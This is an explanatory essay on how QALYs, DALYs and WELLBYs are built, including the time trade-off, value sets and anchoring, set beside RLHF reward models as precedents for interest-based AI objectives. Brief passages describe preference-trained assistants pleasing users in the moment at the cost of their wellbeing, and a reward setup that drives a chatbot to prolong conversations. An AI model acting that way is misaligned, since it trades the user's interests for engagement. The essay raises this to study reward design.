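# QALYs, WELLBYs and other public welfare metrics as precedents for AI objectives based on people's interests

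## What is an interest-based AI objective, and why look to public welfare metrics?

An interest-based AI objective is a goal for an AI system based on what is good for people, rather than on what they say they want or choose. AI developers have no standard unit for measuring what is good for people, but governments and health researchers use several. Health agencies compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which are years of life weighted by health. Global health researchers count disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which are years of healthy life lost to early death or ill health. The UK Treasury uses the WELLBY, a one-point change in life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year.

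Officials use these public welfare metrics to express how well people's lives are going as quantities they can add up and compare with costs. Anyone who wants to train or judge an AI system by people's interests has to do something similar.

### How assistants learn from preferences

AI assistants learn much of their behaviour from preferences that people express, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that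 score well. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and many teams use an AI system instead of people to compare answers.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

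A gap of zero gives answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. They only rank answers, and a highly ranked answer may still do the reader no good. Lambert makes a related point about the data, which is that the answer people choose need not be correct, only better than the one beside it.

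That one number also combines many different things. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that training then reduced their feedback to one signal. A deep moral commitment and a passing taste in style count in the same way. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that people's preferences often lean towards immediate satisfaction. A student may well prefer a finished essay to a hint, for example. A system that learns from quick judgements may therefore satisfy users in the moment at the expense of their thinking, relationships, mood or independence.

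### Six possible targets

Preferences are only one possible target for an AI developer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six targets that people in the field tended to conflate.

| Target | What the system does | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally tells it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
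| Expressed intentions | What the user means by the instruction | The intention may be misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows that they prefer | People choose things that hurt them or others, and people with few opportunities learn to want less |
| Ideal preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to do harm |
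| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | It gives no rule for trade-offs between people |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society sees it | People disagree about the values and about who should pick them |

Suppose a man who has slept badly for a month asks an assistant at two in the morning to continue an interactive story. His instruction and his revealed preference are both to continue, since he has done the same every night that week. If he understood how the late nights were affecting his work, he might or might not want to stop. It is in his interest to sleep, whatever he would say about it.

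A person's interests, in this sense, are whatever meets their needs and makes their life go well. Nobody can observe interests directly, but Gabriel thinks researchers can gather evidence on both what people believe contributes to their wellbeing and which lives in fact go well. His examples of what matters include health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. He thinks a system that served people's interests rather than their preferences would not help them harm themselves and, in a group, would be less likely to harm others.

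He ultimately prefers moral principles that can combine a person's own direction with objective limits, because he finds interests insufficient on their own. Stealing may be in someone's interest without being permissible. An account of interests also leaves open whose interests count, such as those of future people or animals, and may miss things that matter for other reasons, such as the natural environment. He still treats "do not act against human interests" as a rough boundary on acceptable AI.

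Paternalism is the other standing objection. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes making human flourishing a technical target, but warns that such a system could impose a narrow set of values on its users in the name of their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out philosophers' reply that a view about what is good for people does not by itself justify interfering with them, and that autonomy may be one of the things that are good for them. This reply is sound as philosophy, but less reassuring once the view becomes a training target, because training moves a system towards whatever scores well, and respect for autonomy will not restrain the system unless it is included in the score.

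### Three accounts of what is good for a person

Gabriel describes the disagreement about wellbeing as relatively narrow. Philosophers agree on many examples of what is good for people but disagree about what makes them good, and designing a measure requires choosing between their explanations. Theories of wellbeing are usually divided into three families, a division that *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) traces to Derek Parfit's 1984 work. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists that it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in their own right.

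Suppose a woman spends ten years writing a history of her village. The work leaves her tired and anxious most days, and she loses touch with her friends, though she doesn't much mind that. She finishes the book, which is what she wanted most.

- A hedonist would give her ten years a low score, since she felt bad for most of them.
- A desire theorist would give them a high score, since her strongest desire came true.
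- An objective-list theorist would credit the knowledge and the achievement and take something off for the friendships, whether or not she misses them.

Each view faces an objection. Robert Nozick argued against hedonism by imagining a machine that gives its user any experiences they like. He thought that plugging in for life would be a serious mistake. Some desire theorists count only the desires of a fully informed person. John Rawls's example against this view is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants most of all to count blades of grass. Critics call objective lists elitist because an item on the list is supposed to benefit even people who neither enjoy it nor want it. None of these objections is decisive; some philosophers, for example, accept that counting grass would be the best life for the mathematician.

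Economists came to favor the desire view for a practical reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. Economists could use choices to rank preferences and put money values on them. AI developers seem to have adopted comparisons between answers for a similar reason, since a person can say which of two is better long before anyone can define "better".

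A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction, which WELLBYs measure, is a desire theory rather than the fourth option it appears to be. On this view, people judge their life as a whole against what they want from it, so the village historian might report an 8 out of 10 after a decade of anxious days.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

In economics, *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates wanting from feeling by distinguishing two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and researchers infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome is to live through, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789.

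Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock, so the next morning he does not care which toaster he uses. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

Several experiments count against economists' standard answer to this sort of case, which was that sensible people choose what will feel best, so their choices already contain that information. Daniel Kahneman's *QALYs versus Experience* (2008) describes one in which volunteers held a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they put the other hand in for the same 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. When the volunteers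 had to choose one to repeat, up to 80% chose the longer.

This happens because people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, and hardly count how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues report the same pattern among colonoscopy patients in Toronto, whose overall ratings of the procedure had a correlation of only 0.03 with its length. A user who gives a thumbs-up at the end of a long chatbot conversation is also judging a past episode. The parallel between cold water and chatbots is a guess, but it gives some reason to doubt that such ratings track how the whole conversation went.

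Kahneman for years believed something like the view that a welfare measure should record experience and ignore choice, but he later gave it up. People's moment-to-moment happiness and their satisfaction with life had a correlation of only about 0.4, and he could not see how to discard either. Even in 1997, "Back to Bentham?" did not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are what finally matter. Its theory was meant for cases where somebody has separately decided that experience is the right criterion.

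QALYs fall on the decision side because their health weights come from surveys about preferences. Kahneman suspected that a healthy person asked to put a value on blindness mostly reports how much the idea frightens them.

### The four choices behind any welfare metric

Whoever builds a measure of welfare has to choose what to describe, who values it, where to anchor the scale, and how to combine welfare across people. An example with invented numbers shows how much each choice can affect the result. Ana sleeps badly, and Ben has back pain. A clinic can pay for either a sleep course for Ana or a pain course for Ben, and each course would help the person who takes it for one year.

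Many QALY calculations start from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, but not sleep. It would capture Ben's relief directly, but it would capture Ana's better sleep only if that changed her mood or what she could do during the day. A question about life satisfaction might reflect both improvements, but the clinic could not tell from the answers what had changed.

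The result also depends on who assigns the values. Suppose the clinic adds a question on sleep. Members of the public, who have to imagine both problems, value Ana's improvement at 0.05 and Ben's at 0.10. People who live with the problems value them at 0.15 and 0.10, so the course goes to Ana instead of Ben, although nothing about either of them has changed. These numbers are invented, but they follow a pattern that Kahneman reports. Energy and vitality matter a great deal when people assess their own lives and distinctly less when the public values states of health, while chronic pain is one of the few conditions that people do not get used to. *Well-Being Adjusted Health Expectancy* summarises the usual argument for asking the public, which is that taxpayers fund the treatments and so have the right to set priorities. Critics answer that most taxpayers have never had the condition they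 are valuing.

**Where to anchor the scale.** *Deploying Experienced Utility in Health Economic Evaluation* explains that health economists usually give full health a value of 1 and death a value of 0, with negative numbers for states worse than death. The clinic didn't need a value for death when it was only comparing sleep with pain, but it does need one to evaluate a drug that would give Ben one more year of life in his present state. If death is 0.6 below that state, the extra year is worth as much as six years of the pain relief. If death is 0.8 below, it is worth as much as eight. Someone has to ask people about death to find out how large the gap is, because the survey only covered pain.

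Reward models have no such fixed point. They are trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change how well they predict those comparisons. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether a score of 3 on Ana's question is better than a score of 2 on Ben's.

**How to add people together.** A plain sum of the patients' own values favours Ana, who gains 0.15 to Ben's 0.10. But if Ben is much worse off to begin with and the clinic counts gains to the worse-off twice, his 0.10 becomes 0.20 and he gets the course. Perhaps the clinic should also count his wife, who lies awake when he does. Even the plain sum assumes that a tenth of a point is the same amount of good in Ana's life as in Ben's. A little evidence supports this sort of assumption. An observer's minute-by-minute estimates of the colonoscopy patients'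 pain predicted the patients' own later ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), which Kahneman and colleagues took as a sign that people share a common scale. That evidence is about pain in a hospital room, though, so it gives weaker support for a shared scale of how life is going.

### Why the public metrics are a precedent

AI developers already make most of these choices, usually without presenting them as choices about welfare. They have contractors, users or other AI systems value pieces of text on a screen, with no anchor for those values. By default each comparison counts once, so someone who labels a thousand pairs has a thousand times the influence of someone who labels one. Outsiders can seldom check the details. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model whose makers have released all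 their human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

A patient group that objects to the weight for severe pain in a QALY calculation can look up the value set, find out who answered the survey and argue that the agency asked the wrong people. Patients, drug companies and disability organisations have made such arguments for decades, and agencies have had to answer them. Public welfare metrics are probably the longest-running attempts to make all four choices explicitly and defend them to the people who stand to lose from them. Their answers are not necessarily correct. Kahneman thought that the single number health economists were looking for did not exist. He thought officials should decide how to measure a state of health, as a question of policy, and should not pretend that survey respondents had decided it for them.

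## How do QALYs and DALYs turn health into a number?

To calculate QALYs, an analyst multiplies the years a person spends in each state of health by the weight of that state and adds up the results:

QALYs = (weight₁ × years₁) + (weight₂ × years₂) + ...

Suppose a patient has ten years to live in a health state with a weight of 0.5. A new treatment would raise the weight to 0.8 and let her live two years longer. Without it she can expect 10 × 0.5 = 5 QALYs, and with it 12 × 0.8 = 9.6. She gains 4.6 QALYs, of which 3.0 come from improving the ten years and 1.6 from the two extra ones. If the treatment costs £92,000 more than her present care, the cost per QALY gained is £92,000 / 4.6 = £20,000. Officials can compare that figure with their threshold, or with the cost per QALY of a hip replacement or a vaccine.

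The arithmetic is easy once you have the 0.5 and the 0.8. Researchers first worked out how to get such numbers around 1970, and took about fifteen more years to interest British doctors in the results.

### From fallout shelters to heart surgery

Cost-effectiveness analysis came to health care from the US military. *The QALY at 50* (Spencer, Rivero-Arias and colleagues, 2022) recounts how American planners in the early 1960s compared designs for nuclear fallout shelters by dividing the cost of the shelters by the number of lives they would presumably save. The planners did not consider how well the survivors would live. That omission mattered more in kidney disease, where dialysis and a transplant could both keep a patient alive but in very different conditions. In 1968, the economist Herbert Klarman credited transplant patients with about 25% more quality-adjusted life than dialysis patients,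 though he had no data to support that figure.

In 1970, two groups independently proposed ways to get the data. In *A generalized cost-effectiveness model for the evaluation of health programs*, written for the Ontario Department of Health, Torrance (1970) applied the standard gamble, an existing technique from decision theory, and invented a simpler one, the time trade-off. He tried both by having eleven general practitioners value five states of health. The two techniques gave equivalent results, but the time trade-off was much easier to run.

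In *A Health-Status Index and its Application to Health-Services Outcomes*, Fanshel and Bush (1970) sorted a population into states ranging from mild dissatisfaction to coma and gave each state a weight. They treated coma as equal to being dead. They acknowledged that the weights rested on the value judgments of the administrators responsible for policy.

In *Social indicators*, the University of York economists Culyer, Lavers and Williams (1971) proposed multiplying the intensity of ill health by its duration. Their illustrative intensity scale combined pain with restricted activity and ran from 0 for normal to 10 for dead, with 9 for unconscious. They pointed out that if one state is scored 2 and another 1, somebody has judged the first to be twice as bad. They wanted "the Minister", or whoever else was in charge of health policy, to take responsibility for that judgment, because it was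 not a medical finding. Kahneman reached much the same position nearly forty years later.

Zeckhauser and Shepard (1976), in *Where Now for Saving Lives?*, used the acronym QALY and had a different idea of what the number should represent. They wanted a measure that would predict the choices an informed individual would make for himself, which is close to what Gabriel calls ideal preferences. So from early on the weight had two possible meanings, a policymaker's judgment and a well-informed patient's choice, and the later literature never quite separated them. (Who coined the term is disputed. MacKillop and Sheard (2018), in *Quantifying life*, credit an earlier paper by Bush and colleagues.)

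In 1985 Alan Williams, one of the three York economists, brought the QALY to British doctors with a paper on coronary artery bypass surgery, just after a consensus conference had recommended a large increase in these operations. According to Fox-Rushby, Mills and Walker's *Setting health priorities*, the paper introduced the National Health Service (NHS) to the QALY, the cost per QALY gained and a league table that ranked very different treatments by that cost. Each QALY gained cost far less with bypass surgery than with heart transplants or the treatment of kidney failure, but more than with hip replacements. Williams also split the bypass patients by severity and found that only those with the worst angina had a fairly strong claim on extra money.

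He called his own data crude. Good weights were scarce in Britain at the time. The psychiatrist Rachel Rosser and her husband Vincent Watts first derived theirs from court awards for injuries, and later from interviews with patients and health professionals. Martin Buxton, who used an early version of their index to evaluate heart transplants, told MacKillop and Sheard that its weights were not ones "that one could rely on", since they came from neither patients nor the general population.

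### Describing a patient's health

The EQ-5D, which dates from 1990, is a standard way to describe health before putting a value on it. Patients report how severe their problems are on each of five dimensions. The original version has three levels (no problems, some problems, extreme problems), so it can describe 3⁵ = 243 states. The 2009 version has five levels and can describe 5⁵ = 3,125.

The EQ-5D's five questions leave out a good deal about a person's health. In *Capturing what matters*, Dawoud, Lamb and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should fund. They concluded that the questionnaire works well for most conditions, but found evidence against using it for hearing problems and reasons to doubt it for some eye diseases, schizophrenia and dementia. A hearing aid could greatly improve someone's life without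 changing any of their five answers. NICE's committees have still tended to use the EQ-5D. In seven appraisals where its suitability was in question, they accepted another measure only if no EQ-5D data existed.

### Asking people what a state is worth

Researchers then need members of the public to say how bad each state would be. In a time trade-off, the interviewer describes a state and asks the respondent to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The alternative is a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, then, with full health at 1 and dead at 0:

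10 × weight = 7 × 1, so weight = 7 / 10 = 0.7

In general, the weight of a health state is x / t, where x is the number of healthy years that a respondent finds as good as t years in that state.

The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. Zeckhauser and Shepard describe a patient who can either live out her life with an impairment or have an operation that will restore full function with probability p and otherwise kill her at once. Success would not lengthen her life. The interviewer looks for the p at which she cannot decide:

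weight = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If she would accept the operation at a 70% chance of success but not at anything lower, the weight is again 0.7.

The same person may answer the time trade-off and the standard gamble differently. Someone willing to give up three years out of ten to avoid an impairment, which implies a weight of 0.7, may still dread a 30% chance of dying in surgery and refuse the operation unless the chance of survival is 90%. The gamble then gives a weight of 0.9, although their opinion of the impairment has not changed. The time trade-off can also be distorted, because respondents who don't much care about the eighth, ninth and tenth years will give them up readily, which makes the impairment look worse than they think it is.

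In a third method, respondents don't consider any sacrifice. They mark each health state on a line from the worst to the best health they can imagine, and researchers rescale the marks so that dead is 0 and full health is 1. If someone puts a state at 70, dead at 10 and full health at 100, the state's weight is (70 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 0.67. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, note that some economists distrust this method because they think its scores are less consistent and subject to several biases.

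### States that people judge worse than being dead

Culyer and colleagues put death at the bottom of their scale but conceded in a footnote that some conditions, such as dying in extreme pain, might be worse. The ordinary time trade-off cannot measure how bad these states are, because a respondent who would rather die today than spend ten years in one will reject it even when the alternative is zero years of healthy life.

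One solution is to compare immediate death with y years in the state followed by a return to full health for the rest of the ten years. At the point of indifference:

y × weight + (10 − y) × 1 = 0, so weight = −(10 − y) / y

Someone who would accept five years in a bad health state to get five years in full health gives that state a weight of −1, and someone who would accept only one bad year to get nine good ones gives it −9. Since no state can score above 1, a single answer of −9 cancels out the answers of nine people who think the state is as good as full health.

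Researchers have therefore looked for questions that limit how far below zero a weight can fall. One method adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the bad state and asks how many healthy years alone would be as good as the whole package. If the answer is x, then x = 10 + 10 × weight, and the weight is (x − 10) / 10. An answer of four years gives −0.6, and the lowest possible answer, zero, gives −1. *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, which valued a version of the questionnaire for children, used a time trade-off with this limit and a statistical model that allowed for respondents who might have given lower values without it. How far below zero the worst states fall depends partly on how researchers write the question.

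When a health state has a negative weight, keeping a patient alive in it lowers the QALY total. The worst state in the UK's 3-level value set has a weight of −0.594, so a drug that gave a patient two more years in that state would count as a loss of about 1.2 QALYs.

### From survey answers to a value set

In *The time trade-off method*, Dolan, Gudex and colleagues report time trade-off answers from 3,395 members of the public, interviewed in 1993 for the UK's 3-level value set. Nobody could value all 243 states this way, let alone 3,125, so researchers ask people to value some of the states and use a statistical model to predict the rest. The Hong Kong team, for example, ran time trade-offs on only ten states and also asked people to choose between pairs of states.

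The UK model starts at 1 and takes something off for each problem:

weight = 1 − (deductions for the problems reported) − 0.269 if any answer is "extreme problems"

Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, show how much of the scale depends on that last term. It applies to 211 of the 243 states, and 210 of those 211 have weights below 0.5. No state has a weight between 0.883 and 1, so even the mildest problem the questionnaire can record puts a patient at least 0.117 below full health.

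The 0.269 deduction for having any extreme problem can also make the same relief worth more QALYs in a patient who has less wrong with her. Suppose two patients are in extreme pain, one of whom also has extreme anxiety, and a drug reduces both patients' pain from extreme to some. Both get a smaller deduction for pain, but only the patient without extreme anxiety also gets back the 0.269, because she no longer has any extreme problem. The term is presumably there because respondents marked a state down sharply as soon as it contained one extreme problem, but a minister would probably not choose this rule deliberately.

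Once a value set exists, researchers don't have to repeat the interviews for each new drug. Patients in a trial describe their health by filling in the EQ-5D, and the value set turns their answers into weights based on other people's valuations of those health states. Analysts then combine the weights with estimates of how long patients will live. The UK got a new value set for the 5-level version of the EQ-5D in 2026. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that value sets are country-specific because views of health vary between cultures, and that NICE wants the values to come from choices made by a representative sample of the UK public.

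### What lets years and weights be multiplied

A weight of 0.7 from a question about ten years is only useful if it also holds for three years or thirty. Multiplying the weight by years represents what people want only if their preferences satisfy three conditions, which Turner and colleagues set out from work by Pliskin and colleagues on expected utility theory.

- **Health and length of life are independent.** How someone values a state of health must not depend on how long it lasts. This fails for a person who could bear severe pain for a month but finds the thought of decades of it unbearable.
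- **The trade-off is proportional.** Someone who would give up three years out of ten to be healthy must also give up six out of twenty, and about three and a half months out of twelve. A man with one year left who wants to see his daughter's wedding may refuse to give up a day.
- **People are neutral about risk to years of life.** They must be indifferent between one extra year for certain and a coin toss between two years and none. Plenty of people would surely take the certain year.

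Zeckhauser and Shepard add that the rate at which a person would exchange a QALY at thirty for one at fifty must not depend on how many QALYs they already have at either age. Under these assumptions, analysts can handle uncertainty by taking averages. Zeckhauser and Shepard give the example of a person who can live for two years at most and has a 40% chance of dying at the end of the first. An operation would restore full function but kills 20% of patients. Without it, the person's quality weight will be 0.9 in the first year and 0.7 in the second.

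| Choice | Expected QALYs, year 1 | Expected QALYs, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | 0.90 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 1.32 |
| Operate at the start of year 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 1.28 |
| Operate at the start of year 2 | 0.90 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 1.38 |

Waiting is best because an early operation puts the patient's first year at risk for very little gain in that year, and a patient who waits may die of something else before needing the operation.

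Turner and colleagues call the conditions restrictive, and some economists now relax them. One framework, GRACE, drops the assumption of risk neutrality and lets the value of a gain depend on how ill the patient was to begin with. The ordinary QALY is a special case of this framework.

Adding up QALYs across patients requires a further assumption, which concerns ethics rather than people's preferences over their own lives. Health economists summarise it as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", meaning that a gain counts the same whoever receives it and however it comes about. Culyer and colleagues had already treated a week of suffering as equally undesirable whoever the patient was. They said that other assumptions were possible but would make the analysis much more complicated, which is a weak moral reason for choosing this one.

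### DALYs count what is lost

Global health researchers developed the DALY to measure how much healthy life each disease takes from a population. It has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Researchers calculate the first part by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by the years that people of that age could still have expected to live. They calculate the second by multiplying the number of people living with a condition by its disability weight. Disability weights use the reverse of the health weight scale, so 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as being dead.

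Suppose 1,000 people in a district live with untreated epilepsy for a year, and five others die of it, each losing 40 years of expected life. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main international project that counts DALYs, gave untreated epilepsy a weight of 0.420 in its 2010 edition. The district therefore loses 5 × 40 = 200 years to early death and 1,000 × 0.420 = 420 years to disability, or 620 DALYs in total. The study gave treated epilepsy without seizures a weight of 0.072, so drugs that stopped all 1,000 people's seizures would avert 348 DALYs a year, not counting any deaths they prevented.

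Turner and colleagues warn that DALYs averted and QALYs gained rest on different ideas, although they look much alike. The health weights in QALYs reflect preferences, usually those of one country's population, while the disability weights in DALYs are meant to describe how much health a person has lost and to be the same everywhere, so that researchers can compare countries such as Peru and Tanzania. Analysts in richer countries mostly use QALYs, while DALYs are common in studies of low- and middle-income countries.

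### How the 2010 study set its weights

A small group of health professionals produced the first full set of disability weights, published in 1996. They used the person trade-off, a method that goes back to Fanshel and Bush, in which people compare benefits to groups of different sizes. Critics objected to the choice of judges, the ethics of the questions and the idea that one set of weights could fit every culture.

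For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, started again with a much simpler question. They described two imaginary people with different conditions, in plain words and where possible without naming a diagnosis, and asked which of the two was healthier. They deliberately did not ask whose life was going better. They reasoned that the same loss of health might damage a person's welfare much more in a country without disability insurance, so people from different cultures were more likely to agree about health than about welfare. As a result, DALYs do not try to measure a person's interests as a whole.

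Interviewers put the question to 13,902 adults in five countries. They visited people in a rural district of Bangladesh, three provinces of Indonesia, Lima in Peru and the Tanzanian island of Pemba, and telephoned a national sample in the United States. They asked each person to judge 15 random pairs drawn from 108 conditions. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries took part online, where the pairs came from the full list of 220 conditions. The online group was far from typical, since 93% had been through higher education, compared with 1% of the respondents on Pemba.

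The researchers pooled 379,492 answers and fitted a probit model. It gives every condition a score, s, and assumes that the chance of a given answer depends on the gap between two scores:

P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(s_A − s_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any gap into a probability, so a gap of 1 gives about 84%. The scores from each survey had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled scores, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Even the scores from the online survey and from Tanzania, whose respondents differed most in education, had a correlation of 0.89. Salomon and colleagues took these correlations as strong evidence against the popular idea that such judgments vary widely between cultures.

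**Anchoring the scores.** The probit scores could not yet serve as disability weights, because nothing in them showed where full health or death lay. Some of the online respondents therefore answered a different sort of question about 30 of the conditions, in which they compared a programme that saved lives with one that prevented a disease. If someone thinks that sparing 5,000 people a lifelong condition does as much good as saving 1,000 lives, the weight for that condition is 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2. The researchers used these answers to place the scores on the scale from 0 to 1. In effect they fitted a straight line:

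ln(weight / (1 − weight)) = a + b × (severity score)

The number a shifts the scores and b stretches them. The formula on the left keeps every weight between 0 and 1, so no condition could be rated worse than death, even if respondents thought it was.

The evidence of agreement across cultures is weaker on how death compares with disease. People in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania helped to determine how the conditions compare with one another. But the household surveys did not include the questions about saving lives, so the position of death on the scale came entirely from the online group. The high correlations therefore don't show that people in those four countries would trade deaths against disease at the same rate as the online respondents.

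Some of the weights are surprising. Acute schizophrenia had the highest, at 0.756, and a migraine attack got 0.433. Complete deafness got 0.033, which makes losing one year of life as bad as about thirty years without hearing. The loss of both legs got 0.494 without treatment and 0.051 with it. The wording probably partly explains the low weights for deafness and treated leg loss, because many people would call a deaf person, or someone who walks well on artificial legs, perfectly healthy and still think that their life had become harder.

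### What a reward model lacks

A reward model closely resembles the probit model because its formula uses a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape as the normal curve that Salomon and colleagues used. In 1970, Fanshel and Bush had suggested building health weights from paired comparisons, an idea they took from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of the 1920s.

Health economists rescale the output of such a model before they use it as health weights. *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia*, a study that used both paired choices and time trade-offs, explains that this is necessary because choices reveal only the relative distances between states. The patient with the £92,000 treatment shows how much the rescaling matters. Suppose a survey of paired choices gives full health a score of 4, her state with treatment a 3 and her state without it a 1.5, but doesn't ask about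 death. Each row of this table fits those choices equally well.

| Assumed score for dead | Weight without treatment | Weight with treatment | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 3.3 | £27,900 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4.6 | £20,000 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 6.3 | £14,500 |

Without an anchor, analysts cannot multiply a score by a length of time, weigh a longer life against a better one, or work out what a unit of benefit costs. They can still say that the treated state is better than the untreated one. That is enough for some purposes, such as training an AI system to prefer the better of two answers to the same prompt.

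Comparisons between replies don't set a zero point for their scores, which matters when the number of replies can change. Suppose a chatbot's developers add up the scores of all its replies in a conversation. If typical replies score around 2, each further reply raises the total, so the system gets the highest total by keeping the user talking. If the developers subtract 5 from every score, it gets the highest total by stopping as soon as it can. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well. The developers therefore have to ask people separately whether one more reply does the user more good than ending the conversation, which is like asking whether a year in a given health state is better than being dead.

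The unit is also a problem, because the gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. Suppose 98% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, while only 60% prefer sound advice about a lump in the breast to advice that is subtly wrong. In a reward model, the first gap is ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.9 and the second is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.4, so the spelling mistake counts for almost ten times as much as the medical error. Disability weights have the same problem. Salomon and colleagues fitted a line that could shift and stretch the whole set of scores, but it could not correct the gap between two conditions if that gap was too wide only because everyone found the comparison easy.

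Health economists have tried several ways to set the anchor. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* (Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2020) compared four of them for the children's EQ-5D, including a time trade-off and choices in which the length of life also varied. *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L* (Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) anchored the choices of 1,450 British adults using the same people's ratings of three states, including being dead.

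Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, warn against setting the zero on a health scale simply by including "dead" among the options that people compare. The usual models assume that choices between life and death are slightly erratic in the same way as choices between two states of health, which is false for at least some people. If a respondent would take any life at all over death, no state of health is as bad as death to them, and the model is likely to put the zero in the wrong place. AI developers who added "no reply" to their comparisons might have the same problem with raters who always prefer some answer to none.

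## Whose judgments set the weights, and what happens when people are asked again?

Health agencies can take their health weights from members of the public, who imagine a state of health, or from patients, who live in it. NICE and the Dutch Health Care Institute use the public's values, while Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers patients', according to a study of people with chronic low back pain, *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences between patient and general public utility values?* AI developers have a similar choice. To compare two chatbot answers about divorce, they can ask a contractor, who has to imagine what would help, or a user in the middle of a divorce, who knows what it is like but may be unable to consider the longer term.

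The effect of this choice is easy to get backwards. Suppose the public gives life with a chronic condition a weight of 0.6, while people who have the condition give it 0.8.

| What a treatment does | QALYs gained with the public's weight | QALYs gained with patients' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the condition for ten years | 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 |
| Adds ten years of life with the condition | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |

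Using the patients' weight halves the value of the cure and raises the value of the longer life by a third. If a patient group convinces an agency that its members have good lives, it therefore strengthens the case for keeping them alive but weakens the case for treating their condition.

### How far patients and the public disagree

Members of the public often rate a health state lower than people living in it do. For example, *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer between general population and cancer survivors* reports that the public consistently gave lower weights than survivors in time trade-offs. But it also cites a study in which the public gave higher weights than patients with bowel or breast cancer. *Do chronic disease patients value generic health states differently from individuals with no chronic disease?* points out that findings on chronic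 disease conflict too.

Some of the conflict arises because the two groups were valuing different things. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia Health States* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical states, though patients' values were lower in time trade-offs. Patients gave higher values than the public when they rated their own health and the public rated a hypothetical state. Patients therefore seem to think better of their own lives, rather than of illness in general, perhaps because they know things that the description leaves out. For example, a woman who has "some problems" with walking might know that she can still get to her choir with a stick and a bus pass, while a healthy respondent has only the description to go on.

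Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of the reported differences come from how researchers measure health states rather than from differences in how patients and the general population think. Whatever the cause, the gap varies too much between diseases and methods for an agency to convert one group's weights into the other's with a single correction.

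### Adaptation and the disability paradox

Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, although outsiders assume it must be poor. Researchers call this the disability paradox. The usual explanation is adaptation, the tendency of reported wellbeing to recover partly or fully after a lasting change. Healthy respondents typically don't allow for it. When asked about blindness, they may well picture the week they lose their sight rather than ordinary life five years later. People adapt less fully to some conditions, such as chronic pain.

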